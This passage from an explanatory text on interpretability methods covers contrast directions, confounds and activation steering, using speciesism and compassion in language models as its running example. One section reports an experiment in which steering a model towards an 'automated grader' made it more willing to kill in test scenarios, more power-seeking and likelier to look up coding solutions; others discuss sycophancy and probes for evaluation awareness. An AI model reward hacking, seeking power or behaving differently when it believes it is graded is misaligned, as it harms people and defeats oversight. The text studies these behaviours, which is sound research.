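Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, looked for such associations in word vectors and early language models. In one test they took six words each for humans, farmed animals and non-farmed animals, and measured how close each group was to 20 positive adjectives, such as "charming" and "brave". In vectors trained on Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter, humans were closest and farmed animals furthest. The test used no negative adjectives for comparison, so part of the gap may come from how often people describe individual animals at all. People have more occasion to call a particular dog friendly than a particular hen, and "cattle", one of the farmed-animal words, doesn't refer to an individual.

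Hagendorff and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, what various animals were good for. It answered "companionship, hunting, herding, protection" for dogs and "pork, bacon, ham, sausages" for pigs. The sample answers in their prompt may have encouraged such answers, since one listed meat among the uses of sheep.

Delphi, a model built to give moral judgements, labelled killing a dog wrong, killing a pig okay, and killing a pig on the street cruel. Its judgement therefore depended on the setting as well as the species. The word "pig" in a short prompt may imply a farm or slaughterhouse, and a direction built from such prompts would then include the setting.

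Later models show some of the same differences. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpeciesismBench, a benchmark of 1,003 first-person statements such as "Pheasant hunting is my favorite sport". Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the statements, and three people checked them. Every statement expresses speciesism, or discrimination based on species. The statements cover 44 species and eight types of treatment, and more than half are about meat.

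The researchers asked 17 models from six families whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average the models called 86 percent of the statements speciesist but only 34 percent morally wrong. The share they judged wrong was 49 percent for fur, 38 percent for hunting, 30 percent for leather and 28 percent for meat. By species, it was highest for rabbits, at 69 percent, and lowest for sheep, at 27 percent.

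Species and use overlap in these data because people use different animals for different things. Use could explain the result for sheep, which is about the same as the average for meat. It can't easily explain the result for rabbits, because if the results depended only on use, no species could average above 49 percent, the rate for fur and the highest for any use. Rabbits help separate the two meanings of status, since they have little prestige but seem to have relatively high moral standing in the models.

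SpeciesismBench leaves out cats and dogs, but Jotautaitė and colleagues compared them with farmed animals in a separate test. They asked four models to continue phrases such as "Killing a pig" or "Eating a dog". For pigs, cows and chickens, the models approved or didn't object in an average of 59 percent of continuations. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused or objected 95 percent of the time. The models justified violence in 19.4 percent of continuations about farmed animals and 0.6 percent of those about the other three animals. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception and objected to 71 percent of the prompts about farmed animals.

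This large difference in behaviour doesn't have to come from a difference in concern. Killing a dog for food is illegal in many places, and companies train chat models to refuse to help with illegal acts. A model could refuse for this reason without representing dogs as more deserving of compassion. Science and Culture Today's *“Moral Philosopher” Decries AI “Speciesism”* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a more recent article co-written by the philosopher Peter Singer. That article reports that models still readily give recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs.

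Intelligence may also matter. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models to choose between saving a human and a chimpanzee, and stated each one's mental capacity. Every model was neutral when the capacities were equal, but five of the seven preferred to save the chimpanzee when its capacity was greater. Stating the capacities may have prompted the models to use them, but people who build status lists should probably add perceived intelligence to the audit.

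Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that trains and tests models for compassion towards animals, found a similar dependence on context in AI agents that make bookings. The agents reliably avoided bullfights but booked elephant rides and marine park shows, although elephants and dolphins have high status by almost any measure. According to CaML, the agents follow their training data, which presents bullfights as cruelty and the other activities as family entertainment. Adding one sentence of guidance about welfare improved the results of Claude models by 47 to 49 percentage points, but those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini by only 4 to 6.

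### Closeness to the assistant

The status and compassion directions may also be connected for a reason unrelated to animals. A chat model normally answers in the character of a helpful assistant. If both directions lie partly along the difference between this character and others, they will overlap.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this difference in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and ghost, with five different instructions for playing each one, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. This gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response was in character, and the researchers dropped those that weren't. They averaged the remaining activations over all the tokens of the responses to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 responses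 to the same questions with no role, or with a neutral instruction such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is

a = μᴬ − μᴿ

where μᴬ is the average activation for the default assistant and μᴿ is the average of the vectors for all the roles that the model played fully. It is therefore an ordinary difference of means, computed at every layer, though most of the analysis used the middle one.

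Lu and colleagues also ran PCA on the role vectors. The first principal component had characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the extreme on the reviewers' side. The cosine between this component and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Since 0.71² is about 0.5, up to about half of the axis's squared length could lie in other directions.

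The Assistant Axis can have confounds like any other contrast direction. A bard or a ghost writes more theatrically than an assistant, so the axis probably includes writing style. This could affect where animal words fall on the axis, because lions and eagles are common in poetry and legend. If their activations reflect such texts, the high-status animals would be further from the assistant than pigs and pigeons. A whale was one of the roles far from the assistant, but this is weak evidence, because a model writing as a whale is in a different state from one reading the word "whale".

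It is also unclear which side of the axis compassion is on. In Llama, the traits most similar to the default assistant included patient, generous and supportive, which suggests the assistant's side. In Qwen, roles such as caregiver, counsellor and empath were at one end of the third principal component, so they differed from blunt characters mostly in a direction perpendicular to the first component. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users tended to move models away from the assistant, which suggests that responses to distress are on the opposite side. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Brazilek and Seawell, 2026) reports that training a model to be helpful can weaken compassion values it learned earlier, to an extent that depends on the subject. This also suggests that a model can be a good assistant without being compassionate.

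Gupta and Brazilek's 2026 poster, *Speciesism in the Assistant Axis: Probing Compassion Vectors in Post-Trained LLMs*, connects speciesism, compassion and the assistant persona. CaML's *News* page also lists a February 2026 project on how far a model's default assistant personality is from compassion.

A researcher can calculate how much the Assistant Axis contributes to an overlap. Let p be the cosine between the status direction and the axis, q the cosine between the compassion direction and the axis, and r the cosine between what remains of the two directions after removing the axis from both. The cosine between status and compassion is then

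pq + r√((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

The axis contributes pq to the cosine, which is only −0.12 if p is −0.3 and q is 0.4. For the axis to account for all of a cosine of −0.53, p and q would need opposite signs and sizes of about 0.73, or one of them would have to be even larger. So the assistant persona can explain a large overlap only if at least one of the two directions is mostly about that persona.

### What a compassion direction contains

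The compassion direction can have confounds too, such as the warmth or length of the responses, and these can change the sign of the result.

CaML Research's *Compassion Probe V7 (Style-Controlled)* (2026) presents a probe for Llama 3.1 8B that distinguishes text about animals' welfare from text about their economic or practical value. The probe comes from 106 pairs, each with one text of each kind. CaML Research tried to avoid differences in style by giving both texts the same neutral academic tone and similar length. This is better than most compassion contrasts, because neither warmth nor length should separate the two sides.

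The probe classified 97.7 percent of texts correctly at layer 12, the recommended layer, and between 93 and 95.3 percent at the other three layers. CaML also tested it on text the model had written, using the Animal Harm Benchmark, which rates how responses treat animals. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.428 with the benchmark's, so they accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in the ratings. This is useful but far below what the accuracy on matched pairs would suggest. The training pairs came from the benchmark's scenarios, so the correlation might be lower with unrelated questions.

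Even with style controlled, the texts in one pair share a tone but differ in topic. The compassionate text explains that fish have the nerves to detect harmful stimuli and behave less stressed when they receive painkillers. The other explains that reducing stress in fish improves the quality of their flesh and brings economic benefits. A probe could separate the two by whether they discuss biology or business. The compassionate text also gives only evidence that fish feel pain and expresses no care for them, so someone could write it without compassion.

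This probe could score farmed animals low simply because texts about pigs and chickens often mention yields and prices. The difference between high-status and low-status animals would then have a positive projection onto the compassion direction. If the direction came from responses that talk about suffering, the same farmed animals could score high because texts about them mention slaughter, and the projection would be negative, even though the animal words and the model were the same.

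According to CaML, the probe may not work outside animal welfare or in other models, and it measures how a model talks about animals, which may differ from how it would act. The probe is also weak on responding to the number of animals affected and on treating species equally. The second weakness matters most here, because a researcher who projects a status direction onto the probe wants to know how the model treats different species. *Assert, Don't Describe* adds another control by also matching the vocabulary of the two sides.

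### Rival explanations and what they predict

Suppose the direction from low- to high-status animals has a clearly negative projection onto a compassion direction. This would be unexpected, since people generally show more concern for high-status animals. At least five things could explain it.

The model may represent low-status animals as more deserving of compassion, perhaps because people treat them worse. But this doesn't fit well with the behavior of models that refuse to continue sentences about eating dogs and readily continue those about eating pigs. A positive projection, meaning that the model represents high-status animals as more deserving, would be easier to believe.

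As in the four-axis example, the overlap may come entirely from association with suffering, in which case the model could treat all the animals with equal concern.

**Emotional tone.** In Leach's word vectors, companion animals had the most positive associations of the four animal groups and unappealing wild animals the least positive. The pleasant animals will be on the opposite side from compassion if the compassionate responses are mostly about sad events, and should be on the same side if the responses are warm and cheerful.

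The low-status list may be more about farming than the high-status list. If the compassionate examples are also more about farming than the indifferent ones, this shared topic will make the two directions overlap even if nobody in the texts suffers.

**Closeness to the assistant persona.** The high-status animals may be further from the assistant, and the compassionate responses closer to it.

All five explanations fit the same negative number, so the researcher needs new word lists for which they predict different results. In the table, the first word in each pair takes the place of the high-status animal.

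| Explanation | The negative projection should appear with | It should be near zero with |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal concern | Animals from the same setting for which the model shows unequal concern in its answers | Objects that differ in prestige (palace, shed) |
| Suffering contexts | Dog breeds that differ in how often laboratories use them (poodle, beagle) | Wild animals that differ in prestige (lion, hyena) |
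| Emotional tone | Pleasant and unpleasant things that aren't animals (sunshine, mould) | High- and low-status animals that people find equally pleasant |
| Topic | Objects from outside and inside farming (yacht, tractor) | Two animals from the same farm (sheepdog, pig) |
| Assistant persona | Roles far from and close to the assistant (bard, reviewer) | Animals with equal projections onto the Assistant Axis |

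The predictions of zero assume that the explanation in that row is the only one that applies. No single pair is decisive, because the two animals always differ in more than one way. Hyenas are less prestigious than lions, but people also find them more disgusting. Sheepdogs and pigs both live on farms, but pigs are usually raised for slaughter. Crossed word lists, which vary two properties separately, can help separate some of these differences.

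Invented animals avoid many of the associations that real ones have. CaML tested models with an invented animal, the Pardimulon, to see whether compassion training carries over to unknown species. The original model named Pardimulons as the main sufferers in 9 of 20 responses, and the model trained on compassion data did so in 19 of 20. To test status, a researcher could describe one invented animal as revered and another as despised, and say nothing else about them. A negative projection would then be hard to attribute to associations with slaughter or farming. Tone could still explain it, because "revered" is a more pleasant word than "despised".

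Several of the explanations may be partly true. Projecting the average difference onto the compassion direction, without rescaling it, is a better way to compare word lists than a cosine, which also changes when the difference gets longer or shorter for unrelated reasons. In the four-axis example this projection was −1.6. If it were only −0.7 for pairs like lion and hyena, a little over half of the original value would depend on something these pairs lack, which could be suffering or farming.

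## Whether steering shows what a direction represents

Suppose a researcher adds the animal status direction to a model's activations while it describes a hamster, and the model starts calling the hamster noble. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but doesn't necessarily mean that the direction represents status. *Line of Sight* (2025) gives the usual reason for running such tests. Probes often find features that have no effect on a model's output, so anyone who claims that the model uses a direction has to show that adding it changes the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise treats reading a concept and steering with it together as a stricter test than either alone.

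This is correct. But to conclude that a direction represents the concept because adding it changes the behaviour, we also have to assume that nothing else in the direction could have had the same effect.

In the four-axis example, the status direction was (2, 1, −2, 0), on axes for status, pleasantness, suffering and care. Suppose the researcher rates how favourably the model describes the hamster, and one unit along each axis changes the rating by 0.1, 0.8, −0.5 and 0 respectively. Adding the direction then raises the rating by 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.0. The experiment succeeds, but nine tenths of the effect comes from pleasantness and suffering.

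### Directions that can be read but don't steer

A direction can also read a concept well and do nothing when added. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why. They measure how much steering raises the total probability of the tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small step along a direction v, the change is the product of three factors:

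σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv lists how much v raises each token's score (before the model turns scores into probabilities), and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its probability. Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity (whether v affects the output at all), responsiveness (whether the context leaves room for the concept) and alignment (whether v favours the right tokens).

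Suppose "cannot" has a probability of 20 percent, and v raises its score by 1 and leaves every other token's score unchanged. Both standard deviations are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and the correlation is 1, so the probability rises at a rate of 0.16 per unit of steering. In a context where "cannot" starts at 0.1 percent, the same direction raises its probability at a rate of only 0.001. A researcher who tried only the second context might wrongly conclude that the direction has nothing to do with refusal.

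Across 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction suppressed the concept. The output was sensitive to relatively few directions, with a median participation ratio between 23 and 47 in spaces of roughly 4,000 dimensions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to these sensitive directions, steering improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while detection got only 3 percent worse. Much of what an ordinary probe uses to detect a concept therefore seems to have little influence on the output.

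*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the same problem with the difference of means. Steering with it had no effect for concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, so a failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

### Less sycophancy, or less agreement?

To make a model less sycophantic, a researcher might take its average activation when it disagrees with users, subtract the average when it agrees, and add the difference to the model's activations. If the model then agrees with users' opinions less often, the direction may have reduced sycophancy, but a direction that makes the model say no to everything would produce the same result.

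*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tested both sides of 25 topics, which ranged from matters of taste to settled facts. For example, the user thought the Earth was flat in some conversations and round in others. Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to talk like a friend and say whether it agreed, and collected 20 responses to each statement. Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60 percent of the time. For instance, it agreed that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats.

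Buchan computed the direction at layer 8 and added it at twice its length. This reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89 percent, relative to a starting rate of 93 percent. It also reduced agreement with true statements by 14 percent, relative to a starting rate of 96 percent, so the model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. The two reductions differed by 75 points, compared with only 7 points for a random direction tested on some of the items.

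The direction is not specific to sycophancy, which isn't surprising, because it came from a contrast between agreeing and disagreeing. It is less clear why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. Buchan argues that the similar starting rates rule out a ceiling effect and suggests that the difference arises later, as the model writes its answer.

A simpler explanation is that a uniform push towards "no" could account for much of the difference, because statements with similar measured agreement rates can have very different levels of confidence. Lowering agreement from 93 to 10 percent takes a drop of about 4.8 in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The same drop would lower agreement from 99.9 percent to only 89 percent, and twenty responses are too few to distinguish a starting rate of 99.9 percent from one of 97.

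The choice of prompt also mattered. Without the instruction to act like a friend, the model agreed with only 5 percent of the statements on the sycophantic topics, so there was almost no sycophancy to reduce. Yet steering with the same direction at half the strength cut agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 percent. With the friendly prompt, the same steering cut it by only 3 percent.

The experiment also shows that a direction can predict a model's behavior without being useful for steering it. At layer 24, the activations still predicted whether the model would agree, with an AUC of 0.72, but steering there had almost no effect. Buchan mainly studied one model. In a second, Mistral 7B, the method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96 to 85 percent, which was too small a change to test what else the method affected.

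### Steering towards an answer

Steering can also appear to improve a model's reasoning when it only makes one answer more likely. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model never answered "contradiction", and it accepted that Alice is married to Alice when told that Alice is married to Bob.

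Steering at layer 13 raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0 to 100 percent. But it cut accuracy on other problems from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of the 500. Simply raising the score of the word "contradiction" matched the steered model's accuracy on every benchmark. Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength avoids the damage, but their table of strengths lists perfect accuracy for weaker steering, so the drop in accuracy may depend on the strength they chose.

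*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering follows an answer's meaning or its letter. It uses NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a particular context. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The prompt lists taboo as option A, normal as B and expected as C.

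They computed directions from taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected, using up to 2,048 pairs per contrast. They did this in four models, at the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They then kept the directions fixed and gave the letters new meanings. A direction for "expected" should favour whichever letter now means expected, while a direction for the letter C should still favour C.

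The table shows how much steering raised the log-probability of the target option relative to the starting one, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The figures are averages over the three contrasts and four models.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
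| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Steering followed the letters more than the labels in all five new arrangements, but the labels seem to have had some influence too. Suppose a direction moves the original letters apart by L and the labels apart by S, in each case raising the target as much as it lowers the starting option. If the two effects add up, the two columns should average L and S over the three arrangements that swap two letters, and L − S/2 and S − L/2 over the two that move all three. With L = 3.6 and S = 1.0, the predicted averages are 3.6 and 1.0 for the swaps (measured: 3.63 and 0.92) and 3.1 and −0.8 for the others (measured: 3.04 and −0.65). By this estimate, about a fifth of the original effect came from the labels and the rest from the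 letters.

Most of each steering direction had almost no effect on the model's choice between letters. Gao and colleagues found the 4 to 16 dimensions in which small changes most affect that choice. The part of the steering vector within those dimensions made up 15 percent of its squared length and produced 96 percent of its effect on the letters. The other 85 percent produced 1 percent of the effect, and adding it alone hardly moved the model towards the correct labels either. A cosine counts every component by its size, whether or not it affects the output, so the cosine between a vector like this and a compassion direction could come almost entirely from the part that has little effect.

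There were exceptions. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen followed the labels more than the letters. On a dataset of actions that are bad, ok or good, the four models taken together followed the labels in all five new arrangements. That test used earlier layers in three of the models, which may explain the result. Directions from halfway through the models also followed the labels more than the letters on NormBank.

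Whether a direction seems to work can also depend on the format of the test. Gao and colleagues added published directions for refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 models. The refusal direction strongly increased the models' preference for refusing in multiple-choice questions, but did not make them refuse more often when writing freely. The sycophancy direction had no clear effect on multiple-choice answers, but raised the sycophancy of free responses by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

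### Steering towards an automated grader

Swapping the letters easily separates an answer from its label, but the parts of a more abstract contrast are harder to separate. In another experiment, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B by adding the average difference in activations between 270 pairs of prompts at layer 36. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer, and the other stated that a person would read and rate it.

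Steering also changed the model's behaviour outside exams. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to kill someone in a test scenario, and more violent and power-seeking in text adventures, though less deceptive. On a coding benchmark, it tried to look up the solution in 15 of 100 attempts when steered towards the script, compared with 11 without steering and 6 when steered towards the human. The researchers suggested that training with automated grading had given the model a separate, less aligned persona for such situations.

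However, the prompts differed in both who the grader was and what the grader rewarded. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the person judged how good it was. A follow-up experiment separated the two differences by pairing each evaluator (machine or human) with each criterion (correctness or overall quality). The evaluator direction had a cosine of 0.66 with the original vector, and the criterion direction had a cosine of 0.76. Even a direction found by contrasting machines with humans, without mentioning grading, had a cosine of 0.54.

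The follow-up then subtracted from the evaluator direction its projection onto the criterion direction, did the same the other way round, and steered with the remainders. In the table, "human" and "script" mean steering at strength 0.3 towards that end of the original contrast or the matching end of the component. For the random vector, they mean its two opposite directions. The reward-hacking score is the gap between an answer's score under the stated grading rule and its general quality. Without steering, the power-seeking score was 19.

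| Vector | Killing rate, human / script | Reward hacking, human / script | Power-seeking, script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 5 / 32 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 32% / 74% | 8 / 30 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 22% / 92% | 11 / 16 | 13 |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 17 / 14 | 24 |

The original vector seems to represent different things depending on the behaviour tested. Either component alone makes the model more willing to kill. The effect on reward hacking comes mostly from the evaluator component. The two components have opposite effects on power-seeking. The random vector also had sizeable effects. In a scenario about leaking secrets, reversing its sign changed the rate from 94 to 48 percent, so a single random vector is a poor baseline here.

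The researchers also asked whether the model was responding to the presence of any grader. They compared each kind of grading statement with no statement, which gave two more directions. These had similar lengths and a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The researchers attributed this similarity to a large shared component for "a grader is present". If so, that component should mostly cancel in the original vector, because both prompts in each pair mention a grader.

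They then steered with the direction between the human grader and no statement. Moving towards the human grader again made the model less likely to cause harm, but moving away did not make it more harmful. They concluded that the harmful behaviour came mainly from the idea of an automated grader. This is plausible, but moving away from the human grader along this direction also removes the idea that anyone is grading. With a cosine of 0.8 and equal lengths, the direction would have a cosine of only about 0.32 with the original vector. Its failure to reproduce the effect therefore doesn't show which part of the original vector was responsible.

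### When steering is reliable

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, examines why steering Llama 2 7B Chat works for some behaviours and not others. Steering moved the model towards the intended answer on average, but it moved about a third of the answers the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

Two properties of the training pairs predicted which behaviours would steer well. One was the agreement between the pairs' differences, measured as their average cosine with the steering vector. The other was how well the two sides separate when projected onto that vector, measured by

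d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the two sides and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

The agreement was modest even for the behaviours that steered best. A single pair's difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the best behaviours and more than four times as long for the worst. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the steering vector's length divided by theirs, which is about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees) for the best behaviours and below 0.25 for the worst.

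These are correlations in one model, and the thesis doesn't claim that agreement or separation causes steering to work. Both measures predict whether a vector will have an effect, but they don't show what it represents, because a confound shared by all the pairs can also raise them.

### Several directions that work equally well

For each behaviour, the thesis's seven prompt versions gave different vectors, some nearly perpendicular, but no version steered clearly better than the rest. A behaviour that steered well with one version usually steered well with the others, and the correlations between versions were often above 0.8.

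One explanation is that the vectors share a component that affects the output and differ in components that don't. Suppose only the first of three coordinates affects the output. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then steer identically, although their cosine is 0.5. If both are status directions and the compassion direction is (0, 1, 0), the first has a cosine of 0.71 with compassion and the second has a cosine of 0. A steering test can't show which cosine correctly measures the overlap between status and compassion.

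*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument in general form. Let J be the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activations. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv, so small steps along v and v + u have the same effect on the output, and no behavioural test can distinguish them. The proof requires some direction to have no effect at all, which isn't guaranteed in a real model. Shafran and Geva's finding that the output is sensitive to relatively few directions suggests that this requirement is at least approximately met.

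Their experiments are less convincing. For five traits in two models, they compared a difference of means with a principal component. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet steering with either gave similar trait scores, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. But two vectors that both had little effect would also give similar scores. This is especially worrying for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since partly opposite vectors should normally push a trait in opposite directions.

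The thesis also has a result that doesn't fit the idea of a single shared component. The effects of the different prompt versions were much less correlated across individual questions than across behaviours, and some correlations were negative. If the vectors differed only in parts that have no effect, they should change the same answers. Some of them probably work through partly different components that happen to produce similar average effects.

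A vector that changes the behaviour is not necessarily the only direction that does so. Calling it "the" direction for the concept implies that other successful vectors would be nearly parallel to it, and in this case they weren't. Before comparing a status direction with a compassion direction, it would be sensible to build several versions of each and report the whole range of cosines.

### What steering is good for

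Steering can show that a direction affects the output and isn't just readable from the activations. If adding the direction changes the output much more than adding random directions of the same length, at least one of its components has an effect. In the animal example, suppose that adding the status direction makes a model write about a hamster with less compassion, and adding random directions doesn't. The researcher would know that something in the direction affects how the model writes about animals, but not whether it was status or suffering.

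Steering is also enough when the aim is to control a model's behavior. A company that wants its chatbot to flatter people less doesn't need to know what its steering vector represents, and if seven vectors work equally well, it can use any of them. But it does need to know what else the vector changes. Buchan's direction might be acceptable in a chatbot that discusses films, but not in one that helps pupils check their homework, which should say yes when an answer is correct.

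## How to test a contrast for confounds

A researcher who suspects a confound can change the word lists so that the two sides no longer differ in it, or keep the lists and try to subtract the confound afterwards. Changing the lists is usually better, because subtraction needs a direction for the confound, and that direction can also be confounded. Neither approach helps with a confound nobody has thought of, so testing the resulting direction on new words and sentences is also worthwhile.

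### Matching the lists

Matching means choosing words or texts so that both sides of the contrast have the same amount of the suspected confound. The average difference in the confound is then zero, so it does not contribute to the contrast.

*Assert, Don't Describe* shows how much this can matter. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of passages on animal welfare, 100 for each of ten features of style. For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a language model on the passages with the feature and another on the passages without it. They measured how well each copy predicted other text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none.

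But the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words about welfare. One passage had "moral duty" and "cruelty" where its partner had "protocol" and "contamination risk". The researchers therefore wrote new pairs for both features. The two passages in each pair shared at least four welfare words and had a Jaccard overlap (the number of words found in both passages divided by the number found in either) of at least 0.94. Both effects almost disappeared with these pairs, so they concluded that the model had been learning the vocabulary of animal welfare rather than a stance on it.

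This is probably right, but such strict matching can also remove the difference being studied. If two passages share seven welfare words and one has an eighth, the overlap is 7/8, or 0.88, which is too low. So if "cruelty" counts as a welfare word, both passages must contain it, and they can hardly differ in moral vocabulary.

The researchers then returned to the original passages and matched the test answers instead. They wrote 50 questions with two answers each, one in favour of animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but came to a different conclusion. The two answers shared about seven welfare words on average. On this test, models trained on passages with moral vocabulary did prefer the pro-welfare answer more strongly, by 0.174 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.073 in Mistral 7B (in log-probability per token). Familiarity with welfare words can't easily explain a preference between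 two answers that both contain them. However, the training passages still differed in how many welfare words they had, so the change could have come from that difference or from the moral vocabulary. The answers weren't fully matched either, since the pro-welfare ones tended to be plainer and the others contained more concessions.

The token at which the researcher records the activation should also be the same in both sentences. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture, using Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. When both sentences ended in "dull", the difference between their activations at that word had a length of 3 to 5 in layer 1. When one ended in "boring" instead, the length was 30, and the contrast between novel and lecture became readable only in the last few layers. The names of two animals are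 always different words, so there is good reason to record the activation at a later word that both sentences share.

### Crossing two properties

Instead of holding a confound constant, a researcher can vary it independently of the target concept. This takes four groups of examples, one for each combination of the two properties. Write μ₊₋ for the average activation of the group that has the target concept but not the confound, and so on. The direction for the target concept is then

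t = ½(μ₊₊ + μ₊₋) − ½(μ₋₊ + μ₋₋)

Each half of this formula contains one group with the confound and one without. If the effects of the concept and the confound are additive, the confound contributes equally to both halves and cancels out.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to check the claim that models represent that they are being tested. Earlier work had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary users' messages, but benchmark questions also have a typical format, such as four options labelled A to D. Devbunova trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, then had another model rewrite users' messages in benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5 percent of the rewritten messages as evaluations, even though Devbunova had matched the two training groups for length. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone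 without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's labels.

A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, labelled only 7.2 percent of the rewritten messages as evaluations. This is strong evidence that the first probe had mostly detected the format. It is less certain that the second probe recovered a genuine signal about the context, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) claims. It may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts instead. All the users' messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The informal evaluation prompts were opening lines from a benchmark of dialogues, and the second probe labelled every one of them as an evaluation, even though an opening line doesn't necessarily show that anyone is being tested.

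Crossing removes only the properties that the researcher crosses. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) separated the style of a moral question from the judgement of the action. Some questions appealed to a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and others to consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved..."). In each style, half of the examples described an acceptable action and half an unacceptable one. Shi trained one probe for the style and one for the judgement, using 180 examples of each combination. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores on the style direction correlated at 0.90 with the style and 0.03 with the judgement. Scores on the judgement direction correlated at 0.86 with the judgement and 0.02 with the style. Two other models gave similar results.

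So the style direction wasn't just a direction for the judgement, but the design couldn't separate each style from its wording. The style probe was right on 19 of 32 newly written questions (59 percent), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A simple keyword search was right 75 percent of the time. Shi also trained the probe on three of the four question sources and tested it on the fourth, holding out each source in turn. It scored between 90 and 100 percent on three sources and 52 percent on the last, where both styles of question began with the same words. Adding the style direction also made the model more likely to call an action acceptable, so directions with uncorrelated scores can still affect the same behaviour.

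Sometimes one of the four groups is nearly empty. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) studied directions for warmth and sycophancy and found almost no training examples that were warm but not sycophantic, even after making the two directions perpendicular. That step doesn't add examples, but researchers can often write the missing ones themselves. For example, a friendly reply that disagrees with the user is easy to write.

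### Comparing with several baselines

A single pair such as "hot dog" and "cold dog" differs both in temperature and in whether the phrase names a food. Tuomi addresses this by subtracting several other phrases from "hot dog", such as "angry dog", "old dog" and "stray dog", and averaging the differences. Anger affects only one of the differences, so averaging over five baselines reduces its contribution to a fifth.

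To see what a direction represents, Tuomi scored every word in the model's vocabulary against it. Averaging over five baselines moved the best-scoring food word from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia 1.4B, and from rank 60 to rank 20 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The top-scoring words are only a rough guide, because in five networks that differed only in their random starting values, the same contrast gave top-ten lists with an overlap of 0.08.

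In Phi-2, the five differences had cosines of 0.72 to 0.84 with each other. Tuomi takes this as evidence that they represent the food meaning, not temperature or emotion. But part of this similarity arises because every difference contains the same activation for "hot dog". If that activation h and two baselines k₁ and k₂ are all perpendicular to each other and equally long, then h − k₁ and h − k₂ have a cosine of 0.5.

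Averaging keeps everything that "hot dog" has and all the baselines lack. None of the other dogs is hot, so the average may still contain something about heat. Similarly, comparing "dog" with pigs, rats and pigeons would give a result that is as much about dogs as about status, so finding a status direction requires varied examples on both sides of the contrast.

### Splitting a contrast into named axes

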